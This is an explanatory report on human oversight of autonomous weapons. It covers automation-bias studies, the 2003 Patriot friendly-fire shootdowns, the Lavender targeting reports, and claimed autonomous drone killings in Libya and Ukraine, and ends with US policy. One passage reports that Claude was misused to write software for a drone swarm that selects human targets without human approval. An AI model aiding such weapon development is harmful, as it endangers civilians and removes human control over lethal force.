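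A persistent patrol requires a long watch for rare events. Mackworth's participants had 24 signals an hour, whereas a person supervising a single drone boat receives a proposed attack about once every eight hours. Laboratory tasks are duller than most real watches, and trained crews have better reasons to concentrate, so the exact percentages probably do not apply to real patrols.

These results matter most when a weapon fires unless somebody stops it, because Lind then has to spot the mistake himself. If the drone boat needs his approval to fire, it can sound an alarm to wake him. But he still has to find out what has happened in the strait over the previous six hours, which may take most of his three minutes.

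John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the US Army's Patriot air-defence system for more than 35 years, describes both problems in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He recalls a general asking him how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concluded that it is unrealistic to expect people who monitor automated systems to stay highly vigilant for long periods.

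### Do people accept bad advice from machines?

A supervisor who is awake and has enough time may still trust the machine too much. Psychologists call this automation bias, and it includes both acting on wrong advice and failing to act because the machine gave no warning. The opposite mistake, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, is called algorithm aversion.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment in a military setting, a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy.

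After five practice rounds with feedback, each person saw ten partly hidden pictures of aircraft and had either ten or seven seconds to identify each one. In most rounds they then received advice and could keep or change their answer. In the others they received no advice and could not change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the adviser had undergone extensive testing or was still in testing, and whether the advice was correct.

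Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the rate depended on how much they knew about the technology and how often they had used it. Those with the least background switched in about 20% of rounds, those with a moderate background in 25%, and those with the most in 16%. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident.

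The curve measures how much people listened to the AI, not how often it misled them. Switching is a good decision when the first answer was wrong, and many first answers probably were. In practice rounds, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely better than tossing a coin. Someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to a well-tested adviser. The study is better evidence that a little familiarity with AI increases reliance on it than that people trust AI blindly.

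In May 2025, researchers gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compares the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison covers only the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the AI's advice against the picture.

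| | Young adults | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Rounds in which they switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| The same, estimated only for rounds in which the AI was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Rounds counted as rejecting correct advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The third row is the most relevant to a supervisor, whose job is to catch errors. Bad advice misled the cadets less than half as often as it misled the others, but it still misled them about one time in 12.

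The last row probably exaggerates how much either group distrusted the AI. The design should have produced about 524 easy rounds with AI advice for the cadets (236 people × 5 rounds × 4/9), and the researchers counted 516, so they seem to have included rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. If so, many of the people who "rejected" correct advice had already given the correct answer and had no reason to switch. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

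These results are encouraging about future officers, but they come from a short online exercise with no lives at stake. The cadets were volunteers who earned very little course credit. The experiment also did not test whether people notice an error when the machine stays silent, which is what Lind would have to do with a weapon that fires unless he objects.

Making the machine more accurate does not fully solve the problem either. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. Software that is wrong once in 20 cases will give Lind regular practice at catching its errors. If it is wrong once in 2,000 cases, it will make far fewer errors, but he may have stopped looking for them by the time one occurs.

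### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Like Aegis, Patriot has a semi-automatic mode and an automatic one, in which it fires unless an operator stops it.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado, returning to its base in Kuwait shortly before three in the morning on 23 March, local time. As it began its descent, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. On the crew's screen, it appeared to be heading straight for them. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, received no reply, and fired in self-defence, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

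The British inquiry, which the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises, identified several causes:

- The computer's description of an anti-radiation missile was very broad because it covered missiles from all over the world rather than the ones Iraq was known to have. A descending Tornado fitted it.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit gave the crew no warning.
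- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification system that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they lacked a full picture of the air traffic around them.
- The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms.

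The crew had about a minute to decide. FlightGlobal reports that they were newly trained and monitoring up to 50 tracks. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado once its flight path changed. US Central Command's own investigation found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed the procedures and rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

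According to Hawley, commanders then let batteries stay in automatic mode but required them to keep their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until somebody switched a launcher to ready. This safeguard was supposed to give people a second look.

In early April, staff at a battalion's command post saw what appeared to be a ballistic missile. According to Hawley, it was a false track that investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready" status, intending only to prepare them. But the batteries under the battalion's command were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile and instead destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

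Central Command's published conclusion differed slightly. According to a Washington Post report preserved in the AI Incident Database, Central Command found that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the F/A-18 itself for an Iraqi missile. On either account, everyone involved believed there was a missile, and the second look did not correct the error.

The Army's board of inquiry wanted to reprimand the officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He had warned in an unpublished paper in 1992 that relying on automatic mode would cause trouble. But after the 1991 Gulf War, the Army gave crews less training and staffed batteries with less experienced people. The Army admitted in a briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire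 problems* (2003), that officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had "atrophied".

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, reported that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and that none caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the two wrong shootdowns amounted to one for every 20,500 flights. But they were also two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18%. As with the innocent boats in the strait, a large share of the targets engaged were wrong even though the error rate was tiny. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

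Forces still shoot at friendly aircraft. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026, and that another American aircraft hit an F-16 in early December. The published accounts do not attribute these incidents to automation, so requiring a person to approve every shot would probably not eliminate such incidents.

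### Lavender

Unlike the Patriot crews, who had about a minute, the Israeli officers who reviewed targets from a system called Lavender faced no incoming missile. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call, draws on interviews with Israeli intelligence officers about the war in Gaza. The officers described software that marked people as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. According to Democracy Now!, the list had as many as 37,000 names, and a second system called "Where's Daddy?" tracked people on it so that Israel could attack them at home at night, with their families.

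Longreads (2024) reproduces a passage in which one source said that people often acted only as a "rubber stamp". The source normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just long enough to check that the person was male. Officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the software, Lavender, had chosen somebody. The investigation also reported that Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024).

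The army denied much of this. It said that it did not use AI to identify terrorists, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

Outsiders cannot fully settle the dispute. The 20-second figure comes from one anonymous officer describing the early part of the war, and others may have taken longer. Kahn and colleagues, citing later Washington Post reporting, think the claim that operators had only seconds was likely incorrect. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected how much certainty Israeli commanders required before a strike.

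That explanation shifts responsibility from junior reviewers to their commanders, but it is not much more reassuring. If the reported 10% error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, and checking that a target is male would catch only the mistakes that involved women.

A shortage of time was probably not the main reason for any hasty reviews. At 20 seconds each, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At 20 minutes each, the reviews would take about 12,300 hours, or about a month for 50 analysts working eight hours a day. People would have had to check locations again before a strike, because some targets would have moved, but whether somebody belongs to an armed group rarely changes within minutes.

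In the officers' account, a person authorised each bombing, so a human was formally in the loop. If the account is accurate, that approval gave the people on the list very little protection.

### Which remedies work?

Researchers have run experiments on some ways of improving supervision. For others, the best evidence comes from accident inquiries, which can show what went wrong in one case but not how often a remedy would work.

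There is reasonable evidence that giving each person fewer machines reduces overload. Besides the fan-out studies, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo combined an experiment with a computer simulation and found evidence that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity. A navy should therefore treat the formula's answer as an upper limit and staff for the busiest ten minutes rather than the average day. However, supervising fewer machines does not relieve boredom and may make it worse. There is better evidence for short watches with frequent breaks as a remedy for boredom, but they need more people, which removes part of the saving that made drones attractive.

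**Forcing a delay** would probably have saved the Tornado, according to the British inquiry, because its flight path was about to change. Waiting ten minutes before attacking a speedboat would give Lind time to call the coastguard or send an aircraft. A delay doesn't help when a missile is seconds away, or when the people watching learn nothing new in the extra time, as in Kabul in 2021.

**A second opinion** can be very effective if it is independent. Suppose each of two reviewers accepts 8% of a machine's errors, roughly the cadets' rate. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.64% of the errors get past both (0.08 × 0.08). If the second reviewer always agrees with the first, 8% still get through. The F/A-18 case resembled the second situation, since operators in three places agreed and all were wrong.

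It would be safer to give the second reviewer a different source of information and hide the first reviewer's answer. The second reviewer also has to be willing to object. U.S. Navy investigators blamed the Gettysburg shootdown partly on a lack of "forceful backup" aboard the cruiser and too little training with the rest of its strike group.

Training probably helps, but it is hard to say how much. The cadets did better than other young adults, even after controlling for performance in practice and background in AI. But cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, so the academy may attract people who are harder to mislead. The content of the training also matters, because the fully trained Patriot crews had learned, among other things, to trust the computer.

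Hawley wants crews to practise on difficult and misleading cases instead of repeating drills. The Army has added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses, but he wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events didn't follow the script. He also complained that soldiers change jobs before they become really proficient. A navy could test supervisors like Lind by secretly inserting known errors among the real proposals and recording how many they catch. This would replace guesses like the 54% with measurements and also make their watches less monotonous.

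**The ability to recall a weapon** protects only against errors that people notice, such as one revealed by a late radio call about a police boat. The Patriot crew could have aborted the interceptor that killed the F/A-18's pilot, but somebody would first have had to realise that it was chasing the wrong target.

A timeout that makes the weapon hold fire works even if nobody is alert. When Lind's five drone boats all proposed attacks at once, he didn't answer two of them within the ten-minute limit. Boats set to fire at that point would carry out both attacks without a review, while boats set to hold fire could keep following the speedboats until he caught up.

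No experiment has measured how many lives this rule would save, and it has an obvious drawback when the target is dangerous. After the second Patriot shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless it specifically approved the shot. Hawley points out that this approval process was often too slow to stop a ballistic missile. The Patriots launched nothing more during that campaign, and by luck Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that they needed to stop. Such a rule is unworkable for a destroyer with a missile 24 seconds away, but it is usually acceptable for a drone boat that has been watching a strait for three days, because the worst result of waiting is normally that a speedboat gets away.

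## Have weapons already killed without a human choosing the target?

In the broadest sense, landmines have done this for more than a century, because nobody chooses who steps on one. According to John Hawley, nobody decided to fire the Patriot missile that killed an American pilot in April 2003 either. But a mine stays where soldiers put it, and a Patriot battery waits for something to fly into view. The newer claim is that drones have searched for targets, selected some and killed people.

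Three cases dominate the discussion, and the evidence for them differs a great deal.

| Case | What people chose | What the weapon reportedly chose | Evidence that it killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, 2020 | Unclear | Retreating troops or their vehicles | Nothing ties a particular death to the weapon |
| Near Bakhmut, about 2024 | An area | Anything in the area | A drone maker's description of what later flights saw |
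| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | A gas station | A propane tank, which it never reached | Three named victims, and wreckage |

### Libya

In March 2020 the government in Tripoli, supported by Turkish weapons and advisers, launched an offensive against the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. A panel of experts that monitored the arms embargo on Libya wrote in a report to the United Nations (2021) that Haftar's convoys and retreating soldiers were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by large drones or by "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". The panel said the autonomous weapons had a true "fire, forget and find" capability because their users had programmed them to attack without a data link.

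The Kargu-2 is a small, four-rotor Turkish loitering munition. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) reports that the Kargu-2 has an autonomous mode for attacking without a link to its operator.

The panel did not name anyone killed by a Kargu-2. Its use of "or" leaves unclear which kind of drone attacked which convoy. bne IntelliNews' *Turkey ‘possibly behind world’s first battlefield killing by autonomous combat drone’* points out that the panel's report does not establish whether the Kargu-2 was in autonomous or manual mode. The panel had little reason to find out, since sending the weapon to Libya broke the embargo regardless of the mode used. It based its account of the fighting partly on confidential military sources, think-tank papers and social media commentary.

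Some retellings made the case sound stronger. ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* says that Haftar's forces suffered "significant casualties" as a result of the drones. In the panel's report, that phrase comes right after a mention of the Pantsir, an air-defence missile system, and most naturally describes losses of Pantsirs. The ICRC account does acknowledge that the panel never said outright that unsupervised robots had killed people.

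Anonymous sources told Al-Monitor that the drones flew themselves only to the target area, where operators on the ground decided whether to strike. If that is true, the Kargu-2 was used semi-autonomously in Libya. Nobody has confirmed this version either. The case is decent evidence that a weapon with an autonomous mode was present in a war, but very weak evidence that it killed anyone in that mode.

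### A field near Bakhmut

New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reported on 10 June that Ukraine had tested drones set to destroy anything in a given area. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. According to SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered ‘Terminator’ Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026), he described a single test about two years earlier, near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in which ten quadcopters flew several kilometres to the area, then switched to what he called "Terminator mode".

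Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says that from then on the drones had no communications link, searched for targets with onboard software and attacked without human approval. People had set a boundary, and the drones selected targets within it. This would make them autonomous weapons under either the Pentagon's definition or the Red Cross's.

With the link cut, no operator could watch the attacks. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that crews later sent piloted drones to look, and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". On a busy front, artillery or another drone crew might have killed the soldiers. Film of the area from just before the test would largely settle whether they did. The result also falls short of Kokhanovskyy's claim that "we know everything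 will be dead". If one drone hit each soldier and one hit the truck, the other seven missed or found nothing.

All of these accounts rely on Kokhanovskyy, and Kyiv has not confirmed the test. He sells drones, so he benefits if people believe Ukrainian drones can do this. On the other hand, he made the claim at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, and the claim embarrasses a government that says it has no such weapons. The date is also uncertain. Two years before the report would be mid-2024, when Ukrainian troops were defending Chasiv Yar, but SOFX places the test during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, which fits 2023 better.

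The story is plausible, because software that recognises a vehicle or a person in a video image was already cheap and common by then. But its only witness has a stake in it. In August the UN secretary-general and the president of the Red Cross still wrote that the world was "dangerously close" to machines targeting humans autonomously, according to Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026). They evidently did not think this had already happened.

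### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. One exploded nearby and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Seven weeks later The New York Times reported that this drone had been flying without human control. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the evidence, which came from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and investigators who had examined the wreckage:

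- **No link.** The drone carried a camera but no antenna for communicating with an operator. It flew in a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting.
- **A map.** Its computer, an Nvidia Jetson Orin that costs a few hundred dollars, held pictures of the terrain, which the drone could compare with what its camera saw to stay on course.
- **A list of targets.** The experts said the code showed which kinds of object the drone had learned to recognise and attack.

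The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody could steer the drone or call it off. It does not show that the drone chose its target, since a cruise missile with fixed coordinates also needs no operator after launch. Terrain matching is only a way to navigate. Evidence that the drone selected a target has to come from its code, which only Ukrainian experts, who belong to one side in the war, have described.

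Some outside evidence supports the claims about the hardware. Times reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones and photographed the computer in each, though the article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians. According to The Insider, Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the part was a Jetson Orin and said it does not sell the part in Russia but cannot track resale.

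In the investigators' reconstruction, an operator programmed the drone to fly to this gas station, where it was supposed to find a propane tank by itself. The Insider reports that it failed to get around a building next to the gas station and blew up. So no person chose the three victims killed by this steering error, and as far as anyone knows, the software did not choose them either.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". This is only partly right, because they also selected a place. Tanks at one gas station are arguably a "specific target group" in the Pentagon's sense, like the flotilla an officer marks on a screen. If so, the drone was semi-autonomous, even though no operator was in the loop. But if it would have attacked any target it recognised along the way, it was autonomous.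 The published descriptions of the code don't show whether it would have.

Either way, this is the best-documented case of the three. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented time that a Russian drone with an autonomous system had killed civilians. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) quotes a Ukrainian commander who called such weapons "a risk for the whole world". The case also shows that a drone with no operator can kill the wrong people before its target-recognition software could misidentify a target. A pilot might have seen the building and flown round it. But a person made the decision that most endangered civilians, which was to send explosives to a gas station in a city.

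### Where the software came from

Some readers have connected the Zaporizhzhia drone with a separate drone project. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described a small team in Russia, probably freelancers, who had used its model Claude to write software for a swarm of exploding drones. The design let an onboard model select targets, including people, and order a detonation without a human in the loop. The team trained its recognition software on Ukrainian combat footage and used a point in the Donetsk region as its demonstration target.

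Castellanos-Jankiewicz's article links its mention of the three deaths to a Guardian news item about this discovery. Anthropic's account does not support the connection. Anthropic names no strike or drone in service, and says the team tested in simulation and on real circuit boards. The team began work only in mid-May 2026, and Ukraine says Russia was already testing autonomous drones over Zaporizhzhia that month.

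The V2U, a Russian drone that carries up to three kilograms of explosive, is a likelier predecessor. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that it is probably a fully autonomous weapon that Russia has used in combat. The V2U contains the same Nvidia computer and reportedly runs YOLOv5, a freely available program for recognising objects in images. The Ukrainian specialist Serhiy Beskrestnov shows a captured Russian drone that can find and attack targets on its own in BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*.

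CSIS describes an incident in May 2025 in which seven Russian V2U drones detected a group of vehicles and civilians, left their planned route, circled, and then attacked together. CSIS treats this as a group of machines choosing a target, but a person could have been giving the orders, because the V2Us that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 still had modems for the mobile-phone network. Those recovered in October and November had none, so they are better evidence than the May attack that Russia removed the operator. CSIS says that V2Us have caused civilian casualties but gives no number, and The Insider reports that nobody had recorded deaths from Russia's earlier autonomous drones.

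### The last kilometre

Most of the artificial intelligence in Ukraine's drone war steers drones to targets that a pilot has already chosen. The pilot flies the drone by watching video from its camera, finds a vehicle and locks on to it. Software then keeps the vehicle in the centre of the picture and steers the drone towards it, even if the video link fails.

The link is most likely to fail at this point, because a drone descending towards its target drops behind trees and hills and often gets closer to the enemy's jammers. Without the software, the pilot loses the picture in the last few seconds and the drone usually misses.

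Russia's Molniya, a plane made of foam and plywood, is the clearest example of how cheap drones with homing software have become. CSIS reports that the basic version initially cost around $300 and that every variant in mass production has simple homing software. The software follows a moving object that stands out from the background, but it does not distinguish a tank from a tractor. In September 2025 Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and about 400 Lancets, a better-known loitering munition that costs roughly $50,000. As recently as June, the Institute for the Study of War had judged in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* that neither side was using AI drones at scale.

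Ukrainian software can now lock on to a target from an average of one kilometre in combat, up from 300 metres, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers that distance in 36 seconds, so it hits at most about half a minute after the pilot's decision, compared with the nine hours that Major Okoro's munition could spend searching in the earlier example.

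Last-stretch guidance counts as semi-autonomous because a person has selected an individual target, and the Pentagon's definition allows a weapon to do the homing. As with the tanks that scattered, the classification becomes doubtful if the software loses the chosen vehicle behind a barn and picks up another one on the far side. A program that follows whatever moves and stands out could easily make that switch.

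Turning one kind of weapon into the other would take few changes. According to Meduza, the drones in Zaporizhzhia were also Molniyas, but with a computer the size of a paperback, new software and no antenna. An inspector looking at a row of Molniyas from outside could hardly tell which ones chose their own targets.

### How much does it help?

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-supported outlet, says in *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* that AI-assisted targeting can make even inexperienced operators up to four times as effective.

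These multipliers must come from low starting points, because a crew that already hits with 40% of its drones cannot triple its success. Suppose jamming means that only one drone in five hits, so a crew uses five drones for each hit. If the software quadruples the rate, four in five hit and the crew needs an average of 1.25. The crew would use a quarter as many drones per hit, for a few hundred dollars' worth of electronics, and the pilot would still choose the target. The gain would be much smaller for a skilled crew in a quiet sector, or for one that steers through a fibre-optic cable, which cannot be jammed.

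Manufacturers also exaggerate. The maker of the Lancet has claimed hits on fast Ukrainian drone boats, which suggested that software was steering in the final seconds. Ukrainian specialists who watched one such video told CSIS that the flight path looked more like that of a drone steered by a person. A Lancet operator described an AI feature that "takes over and does the job" at the end of an attack, so the function probably exists, but video of a hit is poor evidence of whether software or a person was steering.

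### The belt along the front

Drones have also made the front one of the largest examples of continuous presence in any war. In May 2025, a Ukrainian major forecast that drones would dominate the ground for 15 to 20 kilometres on either side of the line that summer (Espreso, 2025). By October, the Institute for the Study of War described an area near the front where massed drones endangered any person or vehicle that entered. The depth varies by sector. At the depth the major forecast, a lorry travelling at 60 kilometres an hour would need 15 to 20 minutes to cross the area on one side of the line, and a soldier on foot would need four or five hours.

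The danger accumulates with distance. If a vehicle has a 1% chance of being hit in each kilometre, the risk for a round trip of 20 kilometres each way is 33%. A driver who made that trip every day would have about a 6% chance of getting through a week without being hit. The 1% is invented, but the example shows why a drone force does not have to hit most vehicles to cut off the soldiers at the front.

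The analyst Sam Cranny-Evans said in The Guardian's *Ukraine says it has bombed Russian ship carrying drone parts* (2025) that Russian drones were hitting supply vehicles and troops on their way to relieve others around Pokrovsk in the summer of 2025. He thought this had helped isolate Ukrainian units there. Armies have adapted by hanging nets over roads, moving at night or in fog, and sending supplies on small ground robots.

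Evacuating the wounded is harder, because somebody has to travel both ways and an injured soldier cannot always wait for fog. Ambulances are targets too. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russian operator saw funeral procession in Sumy on his screen* (2026), Russian drones dropped explosives on civilians in Ukraine's Sumy region in February 2026. A second drone then hit the ambulance taking the wounded away, and only the driver survived.

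Crews on both sides also land drones beside roads and wait. A hovering quadcopter drains its battery in roughly half an hour, but one sitting in the grass with only its camera and its link to the pilot running can last for hours. When a lorry comes past, the pilot takes off and hits it within seconds. The drone lies in wait much like a mine, except that a pilot can look at the vehicle first. If software made the decision instead, the drone would be very similar to the CAPTOR sea mine, but on a road that civilians use.

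For now, human pilots do most of this work. Meduza reports that the fully autonomous systems are still experimental, and the November Gulf News article says they are not yet in widespread use. The belt is therefore strong evidence that an army can keep continuous watch over a very large area without letting machines choose targets, if it can find enough pilots. Finding them is becoming a problem. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Russia is developing AI for drone swarms partly to reduce the number of people it needs and the time it takes to train them.

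Having human pilots in control has not made the belt safe for civilians. Euromaidan Press reports that in Sumy in May 2026, a Russian operator saw a funeral procession on his screen and steered his drone into it, killing one person. Ukrainian prosecutors opened 2,427 criminal cases over drone attacks in 2024 and 6,771 in 2025. They opened 2,010 in the first four months of 2026, a rate of roughly 6,000 a year, so the rise may have stopped. These figures count one side's investigations, not convictions. Still, a pilot can choose to attack civilians, so supporters of human control cannot assume that a human will be more careful than a machine.

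A piloted attack leaves someone to prosecute and usually a video. Small Wars Journal warns that a drone without a communications link may leave investigators neither logs nor footage. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators could read the code because the computer was not encrypted, but Russian engineers can easily correct that mistake.

### What Kyiv and Moscow say

According to Small Wars Journal, Ukraine's official position is that it does not field weapons that select and engage targets without a human. Ukraine has also backed UN resolutions that stress the human role in the use of force. The same article says that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of an attack. That can hardly be true as written, because Euromaidan Press' *Russo-Ukrainian war, day 1583* reports that Ukraine's new AI defence centre is steering drones on to their targets in the last seconds of flight. A ban on letting software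 choose the target at that stage would fit both accounts.

Even that narrower rule would be hard to reconcile with remarks in Meduza by Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister. He said Ukrainian forces are testing systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently. There are no reports of deaths. Kyiv can say that testing a weapon is different from fielding it, and Kokhanovskyy likewise called the flight near Bakhmut a one-time test. But that distinction means very little when the weapon carries live explosives over enemy soldiers.

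Russia has committed itself to less. In April 2025 President Putin described artificial intelligence as the defining factor in the future of Russian defence, and gave priority to building it into automated command systems. CSIS reports that a draft AI law the government published in March 2026 requires security services to help certify civilian systems but exempts defence altogether. If parliament passes it, its rules will apply to companies' AI software from September 2027, but not to military drones that pick their own targets. Russian developers sometimes describe a human role without being required to. The makers of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that went into mass production in 2025, say that it strikes autonomously after an operator has determined the target, which is last-stretch guidance. Their statement covers only that drone and does not oblige the army to keep the operator in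 the next version.

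## How much autonomy are militaries likely to accept?

The United States is reorganising its armed forces to field many more uncrewed weapons, but its leaders have said little about how many of those weapons will choose their own targets. Its budgets and organisation charts are therefore stronger evidence of enthusiasm for drones than of enthusiasm for autonomy.

### A command for uncrewed forces

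In a speech at Marine Corps Base Quantico on 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command for the whole Pentagon, in addition to the smaller one that SOUTHCOM had set up in April. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) describes it as the military's 12th combatant command, a type of headquarters that runs operations in one region or field. Most combatant commands fight with people and equipment that the Army, Navy and other services provide. Vincent reports that Hegseth wants this one to have "service-like authorities", which presumably means that it could also buy equipment and develop its own specialists, as US Special Operations Command does.

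Hegseth said Ukraine showed the need for a system built to adapt, rather than for any one type of drone. He wants soldiers, engineers and companies to work together and change their weapons quickly. An interim team, Project Agincourt, has a year to prepare the command.

Each service will also set up a component command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). A day after the speech, the Army's acting secretary, Adam Telle, ordered the creation of an Army Futures and Autonomous Systems Command. He told the Army to concentrate this fiscal year on areas including autonomous "fires" (artillery, rockets and similar weapons), combat vehicles, resupply boats, surveillance and targeting, according to *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push* (Demarest, 2026).

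On 30 November the leaders of Project Agincourt, Owen West and Max Strasiser, set deadlines for creating a new combatant command. Officials had until 4 December to send guidance to the forces and tell the services to create careers in robotics, until 31 December to confer with Congress about the command's powers, and until 7 January 2027 to nominate a commander. A new combatant command needs legislation, but West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress does not pass it, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Hegseth could therefore probably assemble much of the command anyway.

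Vincent mentions no rule about who approves an attack in her reports on the speech and the deadlines, and neither does Demarest in his report on the Army's order.

This omission is weak evidence, because nobody would expect an order about careers and nominations to settle the matter, and Directive 3000.09 still applies. The mission statement that West and Strasiser quoted is more informative, because officers tend to work towards whatever their headquarters measures. It covers building uncrewed forces quickly and cheaply and "winning the cost exchange", but not accuracy or civilian harm.

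### A request 240 times as large

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which buys autonomous systems in bulk for the Pentagon, started with about $226 million. Trimble's *Pentagon’s Little-known DAWG Fetches $54.6B In Spending Plan* reports that the administration requested $54.6 billion for the group for fiscal year 2027. All the drone and counter-drone requests totaled about $74 billion, according to Inside Government Contracts. The House Appropriations Committee, which writes spending bills, offered far less, as did its Senate counterpart in *Defense, 2027*.

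| | Money for the group | Multiple of the earlier budget |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier budget | About $226 million | 1 |
| Administration's request | $54.6 billion | About 240 |
| House appropriators | $1 billion | About 4 |
| Senate appropriators | An additional $3 billion, spread across the services | About 13 |

The gap mostly reflects a dispute about procedure. The administration wanted to pay for the increase through reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (McDougall, 2026) listed the group's money among the sums at risk if Congress resisted. The new command's start-up money also depends on reconciliation, according to *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026). Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, has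 since said that a $350 billion reconciliation bill is "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

Senate appropriators object to one-time money because factories need steady orders. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* notes that the Pentagon had committed only half of an earlier reconciliation package almost a year after Congress passed it. The committee still wants $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, so its objection to one-time money is poor evidence that Congress doubts autonomous weapons.

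### What Congress might require

The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence policy bill both encourages and restricts the use of autonomous systems. It would let the Pentagon establish a combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems, according to the committee's summary. The Arms Control Association reports that the bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

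The same bill would require weapons to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an attack, and keep records of how they selected their targets. It would ban using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but not for choosing nuclear targets.

Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat and former Navy pilot, added a requirement for "ultimate human responsibility" to a defense bill. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) says the requirement would block the removal of people from the "kill chain", or targeting cycle. That probably overstates the requirement's effect. A ship's gun in automatic mode could comply, because a sailor can supervise and stop it.

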